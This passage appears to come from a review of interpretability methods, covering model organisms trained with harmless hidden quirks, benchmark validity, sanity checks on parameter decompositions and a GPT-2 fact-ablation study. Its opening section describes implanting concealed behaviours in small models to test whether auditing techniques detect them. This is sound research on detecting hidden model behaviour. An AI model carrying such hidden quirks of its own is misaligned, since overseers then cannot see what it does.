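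*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) shows that an interpretability technique's success can depend on which model it is tested on. The researchers used seven training methods to give 61 small language models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, then tried to detect it with four interpretability techniques. In most cases, a technique's success differed substantially between the easiest and the hardest model. The ranking of training methods by how easy the quirk was to detect also varied with the quirk and the technique. When the researchers trained a fresh model on the outputs of a quirky one, the quirk usually became much harder to detect.

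*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) reports a related problem in Pando. The released models scored only 86% as well as the original Gemma on a test of chat quality, and their written reasoning looked much less natural. Retraining 80 of them on the same rules, with a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, repaired much of the damage. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities improved most, so damage to the models may partly explain its poor result in Pando. This evidence is only a correlation, though, and doesn't show that the logit lens would beat the baseline on undamaged models.

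Zhong and colleagues tried optimising for their own benchmark. A coding agent tested 78 variants in about 25 hours while seeing only one scenario. Its best variant raised accuracy from 80.7% to 82.7% on that scenario and from 79.2% to 80.6% on the others, though these gains were mostly within the margin of error. The improvement on the other scenarios is encouraging, but the same recipe had produced all the models, so the experiment couldn't show whether the agent had adapted to the recipe.

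These benchmarks are still worth using. Without known answers, researchers have to judge a method by how convincing its output looks, and InterpBench separated two methods that earlier comparisons could not tell apart. It is sensible to use the benchmarks as a filter, where methods that pass move on to harder tests and any failure needs a good explanation. Anyone who optimises a method for such a benchmark should score the final version on held-out models trained in a different way.

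### Checks without ground truth

When the mechanisms are unknown, testers have to check instead for properties that a correct decomposition should have. The table lists the main checks that Bushnaq and colleagues ran on their language model and repeats two sets of results given earlier.

| Check | Result | Stage covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate unneeded subcomponents by random amounts | Loss rises from 2.71 to 2.84 | Decomposition: subcomponents and importances together |
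| Search for the most damaging ablation | KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 steps, 40.2 after 320 | The same |
| Allow half, twice or four times as many subcomponents | 6,500 to 7,000 in use every time | Decomposition: number of subcomponents |
| Train again from another random starting point | Average best match of 0.28 for subcomponents | Decomposition: subcomponents |
| Compare grouped components across starting points | Average best match of 0.32 | Decomposition and grouping together |
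| Edit one subcomponent by hand | The model's predictions change as intended | One subcomponent and its description |

The rise in loss from 2.71 to 2.84 is larger than it looks, because the original model had already reached 2.84 after about 27% of its training compute. When the team fully removed every subcomponent with an importance of 0 and kept the rest whole, the loss was 2.94, which the original model reached after about 12% of that compute. The parts that the decomposition marks as needed therefore lack much of what the model learned late in training.

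The third check tests for feature splitting by varying only how many subcomponents are available. Transcoders, the layer replacements described earlier, used almost every latent they had, whether 4,000 or 32,000. The number of subcomponents VPD used stayed flat at around 7,000, which is good evidence that it doesn't split mechanisms without limit. (The main decomposition's figure of 9,972 uses a different criterion for being in use.) The flat count doesn't show that 7,000 is the right number, because on the 100-function toy model the number of parts also depended on the penalty on causal importance, which this check didn't vary.

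Agreement across starting points is most informative when it is low, because two runs that disagree cannot both have found the true subcomponents unless several accounts fit the network equally well. The average match of 0.28 is well above chance but far below 1.

For the hand edit, Bushnaq and colleagues chose a subcomponent that is active at the start of emoticons, such as on the colon in ":)". They changed its output so that the model would complete emoticons with "o", making a surprised face. The edit worked, which supports their description of the subcomponent. However, ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects, and they say they cherry-picked the task.

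None of these checks tests the grouping step alone. Toy models still provide nearly all the evidence about grouping, so doubts about whether toy results carry over matter most for that step. Researchers can also run the same checks on decompositions of toy models, including some that are deliberately wrong. If a wrong decomposition passes a check there, passing the same check on a language model doesn't show that the decomposition is correct.

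### SPD on two sentences in GPT-2 Small

Christensen and Smith applied SPD to GPT-2 Small, which has about twice as many parameters as the VPD model. They used only two sentences, one saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf. They found 96 active subcomponents. In the first layer of neurons, two were active only on parts of Bryant's name ("obe" and "Bryant") and one only on "Woods".

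They then removed the corresponding directions from the original network's weights. The probability of the correct sport fell sharply for the targeted athlete and changed little for the other. For Bryant, removing a direction for both names worked best. The edited model could still answer "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf. They also tested the edits on 100 invented examples to make sure the effect wasn't specific to the original sentences.

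Making the change in the original network is a strength because the test doesn't rely on the decomposed copy. This matters because two sentences of data use only a small part of the network, and SPD could build a new, simpler computation out of the unused subcomponents. Christensen and Smith tried to prevent this by replacing only a random subset of the layers at a time during training.

They suggest that the subcomponents may show where the network stores each fact. The ablation is weaker evidence for that, because the network needs to recognise the name before it can recall the sport, and damaging either step would lower the same probability. They cite earlier work showing that researchers can edit a fact in a place where the network doesn't store it. A useful control would be to ask the edited model other questions about Bryant, such as where he was born. If it got those wrong too, the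 direction would probably carry his identity instead of his sport.

This application covers only the decomposition step. If the subcomponents for "obe" and "Bryant" belong to one mechanism, someone still has to join them. VPD's grouping algorithm would have no basis for doing so, because the subcomponents are active at different positions in the text.
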